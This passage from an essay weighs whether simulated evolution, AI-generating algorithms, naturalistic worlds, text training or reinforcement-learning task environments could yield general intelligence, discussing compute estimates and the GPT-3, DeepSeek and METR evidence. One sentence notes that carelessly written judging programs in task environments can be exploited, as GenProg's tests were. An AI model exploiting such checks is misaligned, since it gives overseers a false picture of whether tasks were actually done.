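Shulman and Bostrom list ways engineers could evolve intelligence more efficiently than natural selection, which wasn't directed at producing it. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't need to evolve the chemistry by which cells get energy. Much selection went into contests between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it makes no use of the fact that similar mutations often have similar effects. Engineers might be able to test an animal's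 abilities with far fewer operations than simulating its whole life would take.

Cotra adds that the size of natural populations depends on how many animals a habitat can feed, not on how many a search needs. The number of surviving offspring is also a noisy measure of ability, since a clever animal can die in a flood.

Shulman and Bostrom say that the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all we know. That range is too wide to establish whether computing power is the obstacle. Saving five orders of magnitude would reduce 10^41 operations to 10^36, which is far beyond any existing computer. Saving ten would leave 10^31, the bottom of the range that Cotra gives for training a suitable neural network by ordinary methods. Saving twenty-five would leave 10^16, which the fastest computer of 2012 could have done in a second.

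The savings also differ in how much insight they require. Skipping the evolution of metabolism takes none, because a program obviously doesn't need to digest food. Replacing survival with "a smooth progression of increasingly difficult intelligence tests", as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, requires someone to write the tests and put them in a suitable order. Expecting large savings from direct selection therefore means assuming that people can solve much of the specification problem.

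### Why it might cost more

The totals are also correct only if the first attempt works. If one suitable world in a million produces general intelligence, a designer should expect to run a million of them, which raises an estimate of 10^41 to 10^47. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's conclusion that accounting for our planet's possible luck adds at most six orders of magnitude. The adjustment may be zero if the crucial abilities all evolved within the last 10 million years, because very unlikely steps should be much further apart than that.

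His adjustment covers bad luck in a world like the Earth, but not a badly designed world. In Avida, for example, nearly half of the populations evolved EQU when simpler functions also earned rewards, and none did without those rewards. Someone who kept rerunning the experiment without them might have used any amount of computation without learning which rule to change.

It would also be hard to know when to abandon a world. If the history of animals since the first neurons were a run lasting one year, the human and chimpanzee lineages would separate in the last four days. An observer who stopped the run in early December would have seen no apes. The plateaus in Tierra and Polyworld pose the same problem on a small scale.

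Adding more computers can't speed up simulated evolution indefinitely, because each generation depends on the one before. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a simulation has to cover each second of an animal's life in a billionth of a second, which is enough time for a modern processor to complete about three to five basic steps. However many processors they had, the designers would have to shorten the animals' lives drastically or run the simulation for much longer than a year.

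### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Most proposals don't try to repeat evolution in full. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) asks what a process that needs less computation would have to share with evolution. He contrasts his answer with what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers invent the components of intelligence one at a time and someone later combines them. His partial list of possible components has several dozen entries, including memory, curiosity and ways to avoid forgetting. The largest successful combinations he knew of had about six to thirteen components.

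An AI-generating algorithm would discover these components automatically. It has three parts:

- a search for *architectures*, meaning how a neural network is laid out
- a search for *learning algorithms*, the rules by which a network changes with experience
- a generator of *learning environments*, which supplies the experience.

A search could generate a network layout and a learning rule. Each new network would start untrained, spend time in several environments, and be scored on how well it does at the end. The search would then alter the layout, the rule or the environments and try again. If the environments keep changing, selecting on this score favours networks that learn well over networks with the right answers built in. People can still supply some parts by hand, such as the types of artificial neuron.

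Clune gives two reasons for expecting this to work. First, computer vision researchers began by writing whole systems by hand, then let them learn how to use hand-designed features, and from about 2012 let them learn everything. He expects architectures and learning rules to shift from hand-designed to learned as well. Second, he argues that evolution has already produced general intelligence with a simple algorithm, which makes learning as much as possible "the only approach that we are certain can work."

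The history of computer vision is good evidence that learned parts can replace designed ones, but vision researchers had a clear score and large sets of labelled images. The argument from evolution is weaker because our own existence is poor evidence about other environments, and Clune himself calls the computation nature used unfathomable.

Clune considers generating environments the hardest and least studied of the three parts. This agrees with the view that specification is the bottleneck. He has worked on all parts of the problem, but this is his judgement, not a measurement. POET was his group's first step towards generating environments and OMNI-EPIC a later one, while the Disco57 project learned a rule for learning. Each project automates one part and leaves the other two largely fixed, so none tests whether the three would work together or whether a faulty environment generator would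 misdirect the other two searches.

### Worlds in which agents must survive unaided

Supporters of naturalistic simulation would remove the fitness score. They propose simulating a physical world in a video game engine and filling it with agents that have bodies, senses, reflexes and internal needs such as energy. Agents that find food, avoid danger and reproduce leave descendants, and the program only copies and mutates their genes. Supporters hope that a rich enough world and a flexible way of learning will produce agents that can handle problems nobody planned.

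Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed conditions for this kind of evolution in 2014. An agent should have to do something non-trivial before it can reproduce, or the population will degenerate into simple copying machines. It should have to manage this by its own actions, and the encoding should not limit how complex its descendants can become.

Both this approach and Clune's aim for agents that learn during their lives. A naturalistic world has to use computation to simulate whole lifetimes, including the hours when nothing tests an animal's intelligence, while an AI-generating algorithm can give a network only a short series of tasks. But the designer of a naturalistic world doesn't have to decide what intelligence is or how to score it.

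That advantage exists only if intelligence helps agents survive in their world, which it did not in Tierra. Some supporters themselves say their agents will resemble primitive animals more than people.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that nature is unlikely to be the best possible environment for evolving intelligence, in reply to an imagined sceptic who insists on a close copy of our ancestors' surroundings. They suggest that an artificial environment could select for abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. That seems right, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Earth were ideal. But a designer would still need to know what to change, and would be giving up the one example known to have worked.

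### Human text as an environment

Training on text may be a way to avoid building a simulated world. A language model like GPT-3 learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of human writing. Its score depends only on how much probability it gave to the word that came next, but the text makes the tasks varied. The model needs a fact to continue "The capital of Mongolia is" and needs to multiply to continue "17 times 24 is". Nobody had to write these tasks or decide when the model was ready for them.

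Using text as a training environment also takes almost no computation. The computer reads the next sentence from storage, whereas a simulated forest needs new calculations whenever an animal moves.

GPT-3 led both Ngo and Rohin Shah, who summarised Ngo's essay for the *Alignment Newsletter*, to consider environments less important. The difficulty of designing environments had been a central reason Shah expected general AI later than his colleagues did, but GPT-3's generality led him to expect it sooner than he had before.

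Another participant explained why training on text might produce general intelligence when most animals' environments do not. Language is useful only to an animal whose neighbours already use it, and the skills needed to run a technological society bring few rewards before there is one. Evolution had to overcome both obstacles, but a network trained on text has language and the products of a technological society in its environment from the start. The participant thought that GPT-3's remaining weaknesses came from its architecture, and that a better one would become generally intelligent if trained on the same text.

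Ngo was less sure. He compared GPT-3 to the programs that had mastered chess and Go. He argued that if a system could predict text so well without reasoning, then predicting text might not require reasoning, and a better architecture would only predict it better. Shah agreed with much of this but pointed out that nobody had shown that larger models of the same kind couldn't reason. A third view was that computing power was the limit, since GPT-3 hadn't gone through its training text even once and so could hardly have run out of things to learn from it.

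Astral Codex Ten finds that progress in language models up to 2026 came largely from more computation and steadily improving methods, without the change of paradigm that some critics had expected. By its figures, better algorithms made each operation about three times as productive every year, whereas Cotra had assumed a yearly gain of about 30 per cent. These figures don't settle the dispute between Ngo and his critics, because a measure of how much computation a given result takes doesn't separate better algorithms from better training data, and better data is a change to the environment.

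It is even weaker evidence about how much computation evolution would need. The faster progress is in training neural networks with gradients, and there's no reason to assume that the computation needed to simulate rivers or animal bodies has fallen at the same rate. Nobody has tested the figure of 10^41, and Astral Codex Ten notes that removing the extreme anchors would hardly have changed Cotra's forecast.

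### Further training in built task environments

Text is limited as a training environment because a learner can't try something and see how it reacts. During the discussion of GPT-3, Ngo suggested marking which passages in the training text contained good reasoning. Developers have since gone further and trained language models on tasks whose results can be checked.

A task environment contains a problem, a workspace such as a folder of code or a copy of a website, and a program that judges the outcome. The model makes many attempts, and reinforcement learning makes the choices in the successful ones more likely. The judging program does the same job as an evaluator in an evolutionary algorithm, and if it is carelessly written, it can be exploited in the same kinds of ways as GenProg's tests.

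In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had taken a model already trained on text and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers, largely on problems in mathematics and programming. The model's success rate on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent, with no change in architecture. This supports Ngo's side of the argument, because predicting text had evidently not brought out everything the model could do. But the result covers subjects where answers are easy to check, and competition mathematics is close to what the model had practised.

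The evidence on breadth is harder to interpret. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates them by how long the tasks they can do would take a skilled person. Astral Codex Ten cites METR's results to show that AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds, and were progressing through tasks of several hours towards a full day. It dates a change of pace to around 2024, when developers introduced models that use more computation on each answer. Training on checked tasks spread in the same period, and the underlying models and computing budgets also grew. METR's results can't separate the effects of these changes. An experimenter who wanted to isolate the effect of the environments would have to train copies of one model on different ranges of tasks, with the same training budget, and test them on kinds of task that none had practised.

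Companies that sell task environments benefit from the claim that environments are now the bottleneck, and developers who want to explain their own progress have interests too. Without an experiment of this kind, a seller's list of improved scores shows at most that practice on certain tasks helps with similar ones.

Language models are good evidence that a broad range of abilities can come from a very simple score when the environment is rich enough, but poor evidence that evolution could produce such abilities from nothing. Developers train them with gradients, which show how to adjust every connection at once, whereas selection uses only information about which candidates did better. The training text was also written by people who were already intelligent, and the computation used to train a language model doesn't include whatever evolution needed to produce those people.

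Purpose-built training environments depend on the model having already learned from human text. An untrained network that has to repair a large program will fail every time, and so will all its mutated copies, so selection has no differences in fitness to act on. A model that has learned from text succeeds on some attempts, and further training can reinforce those successes. Evolving general intelligence without human data would require another source of early successes, which a larger set of difficult tasks or a stricter checker would not provide.
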